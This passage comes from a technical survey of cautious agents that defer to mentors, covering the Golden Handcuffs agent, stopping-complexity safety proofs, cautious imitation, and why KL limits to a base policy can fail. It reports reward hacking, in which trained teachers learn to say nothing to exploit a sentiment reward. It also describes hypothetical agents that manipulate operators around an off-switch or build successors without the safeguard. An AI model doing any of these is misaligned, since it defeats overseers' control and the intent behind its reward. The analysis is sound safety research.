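To prove that the next-step alarms are limited, let $\alpha_t$ be the probability the agent assigns, just before step $t$, to a negative reward at that step. (If the world stops producing rewards, that counts as a negative reward.) Consider a second forecaster that takes the agent's predictions, sets the probability of a negative reward to zero, and rescales the rest. Whenever the reward is non-negative, the second forecaster has assigned the outcome $1/(1-\alpha_t)$ times as much probability as the agent did. As long as no reward has been negative, the product of these factors is the ratio of the second forecaster's probability for the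 whole sequence of outcomes to the agent's.

This lead can't grow forever. On average, measured in logarithms, no forecaster beats the true environment, and the agent's mixture always gives the history at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that the true environment gives it. So the expected logarithm of the lead is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. Since $\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ge \alpha$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \alpha_t\Big] \le \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

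The limit is larger for predictions made further ahead. If the agent predicts each reward seven days in advance, seven predictions are always pending. But each Monday's prediction is settled by the time the agent makes the next Monday's, so the limit above applies to each weekday separately, and the total is at most $7\ln(1/w(\mu))$. In general, the probabilities of a negative reward $s$ steps ahead add up to at most $s\ln(1/w(\mu))$.

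For the trigger to hold, the discounted probabilities of negative rewards, multiplied by $L$, must come to at least 1. Adding these up over all steps gives

$$L(1-\gamma)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i (i+1)\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} = \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The allowance grows only linearly with the distance $i$, and the discount $\gamma^i$ shrinks exponentially, so the sum is finite.

### Matching the best mentor

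The capability theorem counts the steps at which a mentor would do noticeably better than the agent. Let $N_T$ be the number of steps up to $T$ at which some mentor with a weight of at least $\epsilon/\log T$ has a value exceeding the agent's by $\epsilon$ or more. For every $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_T]}{T^{2/3+\epsilon}} \to 0$$

When $T$ is a million, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, although the theorem's constants can be large. The minimum weight $\epsilon/\log T$ shrinks as $T$ grows, so every mentor eventually meets it.

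The theorem compares the agent with whichever mentor is best in the current situation. If one mentor in the laboratory is good at growing cultures and another at repairing equipment, the agent has to match the first when cultures need attention and the second when equipment breaks. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, each comparison starts from the agent's current history, so damage it has already done doesn't count against it.

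For the proof, Ebtekar and Cohen split the mentor's advantage into three parts:

$$V^{\tau}_{\mu} - V^{\text{GH}}_{\mu} = \big(V^{\tau}_{\mu} - V^{\tau}_{\xi}\big) + \big(V^{\tau}_{\xi} - V^{\text{GH}}_{\xi}\big) + \big(V^{\text{GH}}_{\xi} - V^{\text{GH}}_{\mu}\big)$$

GH stands for the Golden Handcuffs agent. The middle part is the advantage the agent expects the mentor to have. It is small because the optimising policy has the highest expected value by definition and loses some of that value only when a rollout or a safety trigger interrupts it. The outer parts are prediction errors about the mentor and the agent.

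The rollouts limit the agent's errors about the mentor. Suppose a rollout of some mentor has a 1 per cent chance of starting, and the agent's predictions about that rollout are off by 0.2. Then its predictions about its own future are off by at least $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$. The errors about its own future soon shrink, because the agent observes that future.

In the 2020 proof, the corresponding factor was the chance of deferring many times in a row, which shrinks exponentially with the length of the plan. Here a single random draw gives the mentor control for the whole rollout. A mentor who needs ten consecutive steps to grow a crop can finish in one rollout of at least ten steps.

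The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off in how often rollouts start. If they start with probability $t^{-a}$, they take up roughly $T^{1-a}$ of the first $T$ steps, during which the agent may be following a mediocre mentor. But the agent learns less when rollouts are rarer, and its squared errors about the mentors add up to roughly $T^{2a}$. Both quantities grow as $T^{2/3}$ when $a = 1/3$.

One step of the published proof is too strong. It bounds the sum of the agent's squared prediction errors about its entire future by $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. In the example with the disaster at step 1,000, if the true model has the remaining weight of 0.9, the error about the entire future is 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps. The squares add up to 10, but $\ln(1/0.9)$ is only about 0.1. The mistake looks easy to repair by considering only the next $H(t)$ steps, which raises the bound by a factor of at most about $H(T)$,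 which grows like $\ln T$. This changes the constants but not the exponent $2/3+\epsilon$.

### Measuring how novel a moment is

The safety theorem needs a precise measure of novelty. Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced a suitable one in 2017. Imagine a program that reads the history from the beginning, one symbol at a time. It can't look ahead and doesn't know where the history currently ends. The *stopping complexity* of a history $h$ is the length of the shortest program that halts exactly at its end:

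$$K_{\text{stop}}(h) = \min\{|p| : p \text{ halts after reading exactly } h\}$$

The *stopping probability* is the chance that a program made of random bits does so:

$$M_{\text{stop}}(h) = \sum_{p \text{ halts after reading exactly } h} 2^{-|p|}$$

Suppose a laboratory's log contains one letter per step, C if the airlock is closed and O if it is open. The programs "read until the first O, then halt" and "halt after seven letters" both stop exactly at the end of CCCCCCO. If they are 10 and 12 bits long, and no shorter program does the same, the string's stopping complexity is 10 and its stopping probability is at least $2^{-10} + 2^{-12}$, or about 0.0012.

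The first program works equally well if the airlock stays closed for 5,837,211 steps before it opens. That moment is novel, and a short program can pick it out. One step earlier, after 5,837,211 Cs in a row, only the moment's number distinguishes it from the ones before it, and that number takes about 23 bits to write down.

Few moments can be very novel. A program halts at most once as it reads a history, so the stopping probabilities of the moments in that history add up to less than 1. Fewer than 1,000 of them can therefore have a stopping probability of 0.001 or more.

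### The safety theorem

For this theorem, the agent uses the Solomonoff prior over interactive worlds. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}) \ \ge\ \frac{2^{|i|+1}}{L+1}$$

then $V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \le -1$, so a mentor acts. Here $|i|$ is the length of a fixed program $i$ that appears in the proof. Whenever the optimising policy does act, it chooses an action $a_t$ for which $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}a_t)$ is below the same limit.

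The proof uses the fact that this prior amounts to running a universal computer on random bits. With probability $2^{-|i|}$, those bits begin with $i$, which tells the computer to deal the remaining bits alternately into two programs, $p'$ and $q$:

$$i\,p'_1\,q_1\,p'_2\,q_2\,p'_3\,q_3\dots$$

The computer runs $p'$, which simulates a world and produces observations and rewards, alongside $q$, a stopping program that reads the history as it grows. As long as $q$ keeps reading, the computer outputs whatever $p'$ produces. If $q$ halts, every reward from then on is $-L$. If $q$ runs forever without reading more, the world produces no further output, which the prior allows.

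Since the bits are random, $p'$ and $q$ are independent. The program $p'$ is as likely to produce the present history $h$ as a random world from the agent's prior, and $q$ halts exactly at the end of $h$ with probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. So

$$P(h \text{ occurs and all later rewards are } -L) \ \ge\ 2^{-|i|}\,M_{\text{stop}}(h)\,P(h \text{ occurs})$$

Dividing by $P(h \text{ occurs})$ gives the agent's present probability $d$ that disaster starts now: it is at least $2^{-|i|}M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. If disaster starts now, the value is $-L$, and otherwise it is at most 1. Therefore

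$$V^*_\xi(h) \ \le\ (1-d) - Ld \ =\ 1-(L+1)d$$

which is −1 or less whenever $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$ reaches the limit in the theorem.

The same calculation applies to the history plus one more action. An action that leads to a very novel moment has an expected value of −1 or less. The optimising policy acts only if its best action has an expected value above −1, so it never picks such an action.

The calculation doesn't depend on past rewards. An agent with no good experience is just as safe, but it may have no action worth more than −1. In that case, it keeps deferring to the mentor.

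The safety trigger would not be enough without the limit on the actions themselves. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives an example with two equally probable worlds. In the first, action 0 earns 1 and action 1 earns 0, and in the second the rewards are reversed. Each action is worth 1/2 on average, so neither of two planners defers if the threshold is 0. The first planner breaks the tie in favour of action 0, but a tiny prediction error makes the second prefer action 1. In the first world, the first planner therefore succeeds and the second fails, although they agree completely about when to defer. The example is a warning for agents with learned predictors, which would have to preserve more than the timing of the deferrals. Suwandi points out that it is not a counterexample to the Golden Handcuffs theorem.

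### From novel moments to catastrophes

To apply the theorem to a particular event $E$, let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that checks whether a history satisfies $E$. Adding a few instructions turns it into a stopping program: check for $E$ after every new symbol that completes an action or an observation, and halt the first time the answer is yes. If these instructions take $c$ bits, any history that ends with the first occurrence of $E$ satisfies

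$$M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}a_t) \ \ge\ 2^{-K(E)-c}$$

The optimising policy can't take the action $a_t$ if this is at least $2^{|i|+1}/(L+1)$. Writing $C = c + |i| + 1$, it is enough that

$$L \ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}$$

With $L$ this large, the optimising policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does. The constant $C$ is the same for every event and history, but it depends on the choice of universal computer. $L$ has to double for each additional bit in the description of $E$.

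The theorem also helps with events that the agent doesn't cause. If the laboratory's fire alarm sounds for the first time, a short program can pick out that moment, so with a large enough $L$ a mentor chooses the next action. That mentor could take precautions or shut the agent down. The moment three steps after the first alarm also has a short description, so if $L$ is well above the minimum, mentors keep choosing the actions for a while.

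Counting to $n$ lengthens the stopping program by about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2(n+1)$ bits, so the optimising policy can cause the $n$th occurrence only if

$$n\log_2^2(n+1) \ >\ L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

Suppose $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum needed for the first occurrence. The left-hand side first exceeds 1,000 at $n = 37$, so if any of the first 36 occurrences results from an action, that action must be a mentor's. After that, the theorem no longer rules out occurrences caused by the optimising policy.

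Cohen and Hutter's corollary about actions that the mentor would never take also holds for several mentors, if the mentors are short programs. For human mentors, the required $L$ would be enormous.

### What changes from the 2020 agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent's $L$ and Cohen and Hutter's $\beta$ play similar roles in setting how cautious each agent is. If the Golden Handcuffs agent expects a reward of 1 forever unless disaster happens now, its safety trigger holds when the probability of disaster is at least $2/(L+1)$, which is 1 per cent for $L = 199$. With $\beta = 0.99$, Cohen and Hutter's agent always takes into account a doomsday model whose posterior is above 1 per cent.

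However, the 2020 agent needs a *single* model to reach 1 per cent, while the new agent adds up the probabilities of all the models that predict disaster. A hundred models with a posterior of 0.01 per cent each are enough to make the new agent defer. The theorem therefore uses the stopping probability, which counts every stopping program, and not just the length of the shortest one.

The new guarantee is also tighter. The weight of Cohen and Hutter's doomsday model depends on the weight of the true environment, but the interleaved programs give every world in the prior a doomsday twin. If one world loses weight, others gain it, and so do their twins, so the twins' share of the total never drops below $2^{-|i|}M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. The guarantee therefore holds on every possible history, not just with high probability, and $L$ doesn't depend on the true environment.

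Suppose the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, so that $w(\mu) = 2^{-1000}$. The 2020 theorem then gives a meaningful guarantee only if $1-\beta$ is smaller than $2^{-1000}$, unless the mentor first acts alone long enough to raise the weight. For the new agent, the environment's complexity affects only the performance results, and only through $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, which is about 693.

The Golden Handcuffs agent defers in a simpler but cruder way than Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent, which estimates what its mentor could achieve and defers more often when it might gain more. The Golden Handcuffs agent has no model of its mentors and starts rollouts on a fixed schedule, so it keeps starting them after it has nothing left to learn and doesn't start more when a mentor knows something valuable. In exchange, Ebtekar and Cohen prove a rate of learning, which nobody has done for the 2020 agent.

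### Situations that mentors inherit

Like the 2020 agent, the new agent can leave a mentor in a situation the mentor would never have created. The new design makes this more likely in one respect, because the optimising policy plans as if it will never have to hand over control.

Suppose the optimising policy opens the inner door of an airlock and plans to close it two steps later, but a random rollout starts in between. The mentor is a program whose routine begins by opening the outer door, which has always been safe because the mentor never leaves the inner door open. This time, both doors end up open. The theorem still holds, since a mentor took the last action, but no mentor acting alone would have let both doors be open at once.

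Two mentors can cause the same problem without the optimising policy. If a rollout ends just after one mentor has opened the inner door, the next may begin with another mentor opening the outer one. A careful human would check the doors first. The designers therefore need mentors that act safely in every situation that the agent or another mentor might leave behind, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave open how feasible that is.

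With several mentors, the agent learns to match the best one's performance, but a single reckless mentor can set the precedent that removes the safety protection for everyone.

Planning as if control would never change hands has an advantage, which Ebtekar and Cohen compare with an older proposal for off-switches. An agent that plans as if its off-switch did nothing has no direct reason to guard the switch. But it may learn that the operators believe the switch works and would scrap any agent that ignored it. It would then have to "play dead" and lose reward whenever someone pressed the switch, and it might try to prevent that by persuading the operators or gaining power over them.

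They expect their own agent to be more robust because it hands over control based on its predictions. When something unexpected goes wrong, its predicted value falls, and a mentor can redirect it or shut it down. They have no theorem for this, and the argument covers only failures that the agent recognises, using its models, as bad or at least novel. If a failure leaves the predicted value high, the mentors have to wait for the next random rollout.

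### Successors without the safeguard

The agent might also build another agent that has no Golden Handcuffs, perhaps for an ordinary reason such as doing two jobs at once. When the successor causes something unprecedented, the safety trigger may hand control of the original agent to a mentor, but Ebtekar and Cohen concede that the mentor may be unable to stop the successor.

In principle, the safety theorem could prevent this, because "this action starts an agent without the safeguard" may be an unprecedented event. If the mentors have never launched any program, the broader event "this action launches a program" is also unprecedented, and it is easy to check and needs only a moderate $K(E)$. But in a laboratory where mentors launch programs every day, that event has many precedents. The designers would then need an $E$ that separates dangerous programs from harmless ones, and no program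 can decide in general how another program will behave. A rough test based on the program's text might work, but the agent could get past it with a successor that the test fails to recognise.

Ebtekar and Cohen offer no solution and list mechanisms against unsafe successors as future work.

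## Caution about what the mentor would do: imitation that asks for help

The Golden Handcuffs agent and its 2020 predecessor pursue reward, and their caution is meant to stop them from pursuing it in some disastrous new way. An imitator instead tries to act as its mentor would, so it is uncertain about the mentor's policy rather than about the world. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applied the idea of a plausible set to this uncertainty.

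Imitation is risky because mistakes compound. A driving program that drifts slightly out of its lane sees a view of the road that its demonstrations never included, which makes another mistake more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if an imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations its teacher visits, it is only guaranteed to make at most $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own driving. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that limit is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound. Later work improved on this, but always for environments that restart. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for a program that cannot restart.

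### How the imitator chooses

The imitator keeps a posterior over possible mentor policies and updates it only when the mentor acts. It counts a policy as plausible if the policy's posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all policies ranked above it. The policy in $n$th place can hold at most $1/n$ of that total, so the plausible set $\Pi^\alpha_t$ never has more than $1/\alpha$ members. Bengio and colleagues later used the same plausibility rule for their guardrail.

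The imitator then takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it, and defers to the mentor with the probability left over:

$$\pi^i(a \mid h_{<t}) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha_t} \pi(a \mid h_{<t}), \qquad \theta_t = 1 - \sum_a \pi^i(a \mid h_{<t})$$

Suppose there are two actions and two plausible policies, P and Q.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.9 | 0.1 |
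| Policy Q | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Imitator, acting for itself | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The bottom row sums to 0.7, so the imitator defers with probability 0.3. If the mentor really follows P, the imitator or the mentor goes right with probability $0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.13$, compared with 0.1 if the mentor made every choice.

Let the two policies start with equal weight and let $\alpha = 0.01$. Each time the mentor goes left, the odds of P rise by a factor of 1.5, and each time the mentor goes right, they fall by a factor of 4. If the mentor follows P, Q's posterior drops below 0.01 after about 20 of the mentor's choices, or about 70 steps. From then on the imitator copies P exactly and never defers again.

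This could also fail if the mentor happens to go right on the first four requests, because P then drops out instead. The imitator would then go right 40 per cent of the time and, because it no longer defers, never collect the evidence needed to correct itself.

### The bounds and their assumptions

If the mentor's true policy has prior weight $w$, it stays plausible at every step with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, which is 98 per cent in the example. All the other guarantees about the imitator's resemblance to the mentor hold only if the true policy stays plausible throughout.

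While the true policy is plausible, the imitator cannot take any action for itself with more than the mentor's own probability $\pi^m(a)$. Deferring adds at most $\theta_t\,\pi^m(a)$. In total, then, no action is more than $1 + \theta_t$ times as likely as it would be under the mentor. Everything now depends on how fast $\theta_t$ shrinks, and Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big)$$

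where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The cube comes from the way the imitator learns. The squared prediction errors of plausible models have a finite sum when the learner sees every outcome. Here $\theta_t$ measures how much the models disagree, which accounts for two factors, and the imitator sees the mentor's choice only with probability $\theta_t$, which accounts for the third.

Even if the sum of cubes is finite, the imitator can keep deferring forever. For example, if $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would defer about 2,000 times in the first million steps. In general, the bound limits the expected number of deferrals in $T$ steps to $T^{2/3}s^{1/3}$.

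In the example with P and Q, the constant $s$ is 120 million, although the cubes really add up to about 2. The $T^{2/3}s^{1/3}$ limit is below $T$, and so useful to the designers, only after 120 million steps. The limit also worsens quickly as the mentor becomes harder to predict. If $w$ halves, the designers have to halve $\alpha$ as well, and $s$ grows by a factor of about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether a better rate is possible.

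In their simulation, the imitator did much better than the bound. The mentor works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation can include four features, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes, and she includes each one with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. That gives $3^{12}$, or about half a million, possible mentor policies. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities 100 times better than the right one. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator deferred 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. If all the policies started with equal weight, $s$ would be about $10^{50}$.

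The last result is about bad events. Over many steps the factors $1+\theta_t$ multiply. If the imitator deferred with probability 0.3 for 20 steps and never afterwards, the product would be $1.3^{20}$, about 190, and an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the mentor would have at most a 190-in-a-million chance under the imitator. But $\theta_t$ depends on the history, and the histories that contain the bad event may be the very ones in which the imitator keeps deferring for unusually long. Allowing for this weakens the guarantee a great deal. Let $p$ be the probability that the event happens within $t$ steps if the mentor makes every choice, and $P$ the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy stays plausible. Then

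$$P\,\exp\!\big(-t^{2/3}(s/P)^{1/3}\big) \le p$$

so $P$ goes to 0 as $p$ does, but very slowly. For 1,000 steps in the example with P and Q, the inequality rules out $P = 1$ only if $p$ is below about $10^{-21{,}000}$. The useful case is $p = 0$, where $P$ must also be 0. An event that could never happen under the mentor therefore has a total probability of at most $\alpha/w$ under the imitator.

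These results require no assumptions about traps, resets or the complexity of the world, but the mentor's policy must be in the imitator's class and $\alpha$ must be below $w$, which the designers have to estimate. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude lower, but they have no general advice on estimating $w$, and they concede that a computer model of a human will never match the human exactly. The result about bad events also requires what they call *fairness*, which means that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action. For example, a client who leaves on learning that a program picked the restaurant would violate fairness.

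### Why staying close to an imitation can fail

An imitator is only as good as its mentor, so developers who want better performance usually train a policy to maximise a reward while penalising or limiting its distance from a *base policy* that imitates people. Keeping the policy close to the base policy is a standard safeguard in training language models, because the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designers want. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, is about how this safeguard can fail.

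The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\rho$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

where $a$ can stand for a single action or a whole sequence. The unit is the nat, or the bit if the logarithm has base 2. Making certain something that the base policy does one time in 1,000 costs $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. Doing something to which the base policy gives probability 0 costs infinitely much.

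If the agent maximizes the reward $R$ minus $\lambda$ times the divergence, its best policy is proportional to $\rho(a)\,e^{R(a)/\lambda}$, a standard result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an action that earns one point more than all the others rises from a probability of 0.001 under $\rho$ to about 0.96. An action with zero probability under $\rho$ also has zero probability under the best policy.

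This would be good protection if the base policy were the trusted policy itself. But a learned imitation has to give some probability to actions it has not ruled out. Suppose the trusted operator never presses a certain button, and the imitation presses it with probability 0.01. The imitation is excellent by the measure that training improves, since $\mathrm{KL}(\text{operator}\,\|\,\text{imitation})$ is only about 0.01. Yet a reward maximiser that behaves exactly like the imitation, with a divergence of 0 from it, has an infinite divergence from the operator because it sometimes presses a button the operator never presses.

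The theorem shows that novel situations make this much worse. The base policy $\xi$ is now an ideal Bayesian imitator with a Solomonoff prior over the mentor's behavior. Let $U$ be the reward function, and suppose that an unprecedented event $E$ has just happened. For any target value $v$ below the best that is achievable, some policy $\pi$ has a value above $v$ and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;<\; K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d \quad \text{bits}$$

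where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for each item, $\xi(h)$ is the probability that $\xi$ gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. (The printed theorem is slightly looser, and this form comes from its proof.) The third term is there because the search for a good policy needs that number as an input. It is probably modest. As $v$ can be any value near the optimum, one can choose it so that the product is a round number, which takes little more than an exponent to write down.

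The proof uses the same trick as the doomsday model. Each candidate model of the mentor has a twin that makes identical predictions until $E$ happens and afterwards predicts that the mentor will maximise $U$. The twin's program is longer by the number of bits on the right-hand side, say 30. Evidence from before $E$ can't distinguish the two, so when $E$ happens the twins together hold at least $2^{-30}$ of the posterior, about one part in a billion. The imitation run on its own would almost never act on the twins' prediction, but a reward maximiser can act on it with certainty while keeping its KL divergence from the imitation to at most 30 bits, or 21 nats.

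After the maximiser's first few reward-seeking actions, $\xi$ assigns high probability to more of the same, so continuing for a million steps adds almost nothing to the maximiser's divergence from $\xi$. If there is no hurry, the maximiser can imitate people perfectly until something simple and new happens, and use all of its allowed divergence then.

More demonstrations barely help, because the bound does not depend on how many there are. They only use up simple events, which never run out, so the designers can raise the safe budget only extremely slowly.

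The theorem proves that a high-reward policy fits within the budget. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that such a policy is dangerous, because they worry that an advanced agent would get near-maximal reward by wireheading. Another measure of distance would not obviously do better. They show that under a limit on total variation distance, only the reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the mentor. A limit of 0.1 would let the agent do, a tenth of the time, something the mentor never does.

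### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, using a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without further training as an assistant, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. A much smaller model, DistilBERT, rated how positive each of the student's replies was on a scale from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

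The usual fixed penalty per token did not work. Either the teacher found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible by comparison, or the penalty was so high that the teacher never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats per episode into the policy. They trained three teachers with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

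The teachers with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, so a long series of empty replies adds up to a good score. These teachers used much of their 20 nats on the first few empty lines, after which Mixtral's own predictions continued the pattern and used almost no more. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Ten nats were not enough for the complete switch, but teachers with that limit used nearly all of them moving towards it.

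GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained base model to the 20-nat teachers in 89 per cent of cases and to the 10-nat teachers in 85 per cent. The total divergence matters, rather than the divergence per token. When the researchers doubled the length of the episodes and kept the total budget the same, the divergence per token halved, but the 10-nat teachers were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teachers were silent more often.

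With a budget of 10 nats, the trained policy can always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering lines like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from real people than from the base policy that models them. Their doubt is a guess about the training data, which they did not measure.

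The experiment supports one part of the argument, that a reward maximiser can easily push an imitation into a simple pattern that people would not follow. It does not test whether reward-maximising strategies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. It also does not involve an unprecedented event. The result was condescending rather than catastrophic, and it comes from one small study with a crude reward.

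### Using the cautious imitator as the base

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by measuring divergence from the cautious imitator. As long as the mentor's true policy is plausible, the cautious imitator gives every action at most the mentor's own probability. A policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the mentor, so a policy that stays within the divergence budget for the imitator also stays within it for the mentor. They sum up the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

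Suppose again that two policies are equally probable, and that the first never goes right while the second goes right with probability 0.4. An ordinary Bayesian imitation goes right with probability 0.2, so a maximiser that always goes right has a KL divergence from it of 1.6 nats on the first move, and less on later moves as the imitation assigns going right a higher probability. The cautious imitator assigns going right a probability of 0, so the divergence is infinite and no finite limit on it would let the maximiser go right.

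The drawback is that the cautious probabilities do not sum to 1, so there may be no policy within the budget. In the earlier example they were 0.6 and 0.1. Every policy then has a divergence of at least $\ln(1/0.7)$, or 0.36 nats, at each step, and would use up 10 nats in about 28 steps. The maximiser must therefore be allowed to defer to the mentor instead of acting. Cohen and colleagues find the limit on the imitator's deferrals encouraging, but that theorem applies to an agent that defers with exactly the leftover probability, and they do not prove a limit for a maximiser.

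The size of the budget also matters more than the slogan suggests. Even if the base policy is the mentor itself, 10 nats are enough to raise the probability of an event from one in a million to about 76 per cent. With a budget of that size, the only things sure to stay unlikely are those the mentor would never do, or would do with a vanishingly small probability.

### Imitating the mentor or outdoing it

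The cautious imitator and the two pessimistic reward-seekers all become more independent with experience, but they promise different things.

| | Cautious imitator | 2020 agent | Golden Handcuffs agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its models must include | The mentor's policy | The mentor's policy and the true environment | The true environment |
| Reward, compared with the mentor's | About the same | In the limit, at least as high | Nearly as high or higher, at almost all steps |
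| Avoids | What the mentor would never do | Simple unprecedented events | Simple unprecedented events |
| Deferrals in $T$ steps | At most of order $T^{2/3}$ | A vanishing share, at no known rate | Of order $T^{2/3}\log T$ |

The imitator has safety advantages. It has no reward, so it has no reason to tamper with one. Cohen and Hutter could rule out actions the mentor would never take only if a program could check for them quickly enough, but the imitator's guarantee needs no such program. The guarantee also covers harm that the history does not reveal, such as a leak through a torn filter, because the imitator produces no history that the mentor could not have produced, and the chance of an undetected leak depends only on the history.

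The same property keeps the imitator from handing the mentor a situation that the mentor would never have created. If the mentor never leaves the inner airlock door open, the imitator won't leave it open either, so the accident that could happen with the Golden Handcuffs agent cannot happen here. All of this assumes that the mentor's true policy stays plausible and that the mentor acts only on what the imitator can also observe.

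The imitator also copies the mentor's failings. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a good action and a worse one, a successful imitator keeps doing the same, while the 2020 agent learns to favour the better action. A maximiser held close to the cautious imitator falls between the two, but much nearer to the imitator in this example. Spread over a million choices, a budget of 10 nats raises the share of the better action from 50 to only about 50.2 per cent. With an ordinary imitation, the trouble came from a permanent switch that used little of the budget. That switch is no longer available, because the mentor's coin stays fair.

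An agent can still outperform its typical mentor when the mentor is a group. Suppose the trusted policy is to pick one of 1,000 people at random and let that person act throughout, and one of them is an expert. A single divergence of 6.9 nats from that policy is then enough to get the expert's behavior from that point on. Such an agent would be far better than the average mentor, though no better than the best. Cohen and colleagues expect their proposal to reach "decently-superhuman performance" and say they have no roadmap to anything higher.

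In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that rewards cannot always be extrapolated to new situations either, and that wherever they can, normal behavior probably can be too. A further reply argued that rewards can be extrapolated further, because a person can sensibly reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to imagine taking the steps that led to it.

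That seems right about chess, where the winning moves are all of a familiar kind and a pessimistic reward-seeker could learn to combine them better than its mentor does. Malaria is a harder case, because taking an action that will probably end it would itself be unprecedented. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent will not bring about an outcome that takes more skill than its mentors have, if the outcome is simple enough to describe. For such outcomes, the pessimistic agent has to wait for a mentor, just as the imitator does.

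## Bounds on mistakes and requests for help in simpler worlds

The agents described so far work in almost any world that a program can simulate, but this generality weakens their guarantees. Nobody knows how fast the 2020 agent learns, and the rate for the Golden Handcuffs agent is measured against a mentor who starts from whatever situation the agent is already in. If designers assume a simpler world, they can limit both the agent's mistakes and its requests for help. The limit on mistakes includes the full loss from falling into a trap.

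### A mentor who never enters a trap

Kosoy proved a bound of this kind for *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which the agent can delegate an action to an advisor (that is, defer to a mentor). The world is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and the agent knows the reward in each state, but not how actions change the state or how the mentor behaves. It starts with $N$ equally probable hypotheses, each of which specifies both of these unknowns, and one of the hypotheses is true.

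The mentor must be *$\epsilon$-sane*, which means that in every state it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and it takes a long-term optimal action with probability above $\epsilon$. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* improved on an earlier version of the theory, in which the optimal action had to be the mentor's most likely choice.

The agent works as follows:

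1. Every $T$ steps, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it consults all the hypotheses it still holds. If any of them predicts that the mentor would never take this action in this state, the agent defers.
3. It updates its posterior on the new state and on any action by the mentor, then discards every hypothesis whose probability has dropped below a threshold $\eta$.

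If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then until the next draw it takes any action that all the remaining hypotheses permit, and defers to the mentor if no such action exists.

The check in step 2 keeps the agent out of traps as long as the agent still holds the true hypothesis. Any action that passes is then one the mentor might really take, and a sane mentor takes only safe actions.

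The agent rarely defers because it learns something each time it does. Suppose it wants to open a red valve. One hypothesis predicts that the mentor opens the valve 20 per cent of the time, and an equally probable one predicts that the mentor never does. The agent defers. If the mentor opens the valve, the agent rules out the second hypothesis. Each time the mentor does something else, the odds of the first hypothesis fall by a fifth, and after 21 such deferrals its probability is below 1 per cent. In general, the agent gains at least about $\eta\epsilon$ nats of information per deferral on average. Its initial uncertainty is $\ln N$ nats, so it can expect to defer on the order of $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$ times.

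A lower threshold $\eta$ means more deferrals but a smaller chance of discarding the truth, which is at most $\eta(N-1)$. With the best choice of $\eta$ and $T$, Kosoy's bound is

$$\text{regret} \le C\,\Big(N^6 \ln N\,\big(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\big)(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

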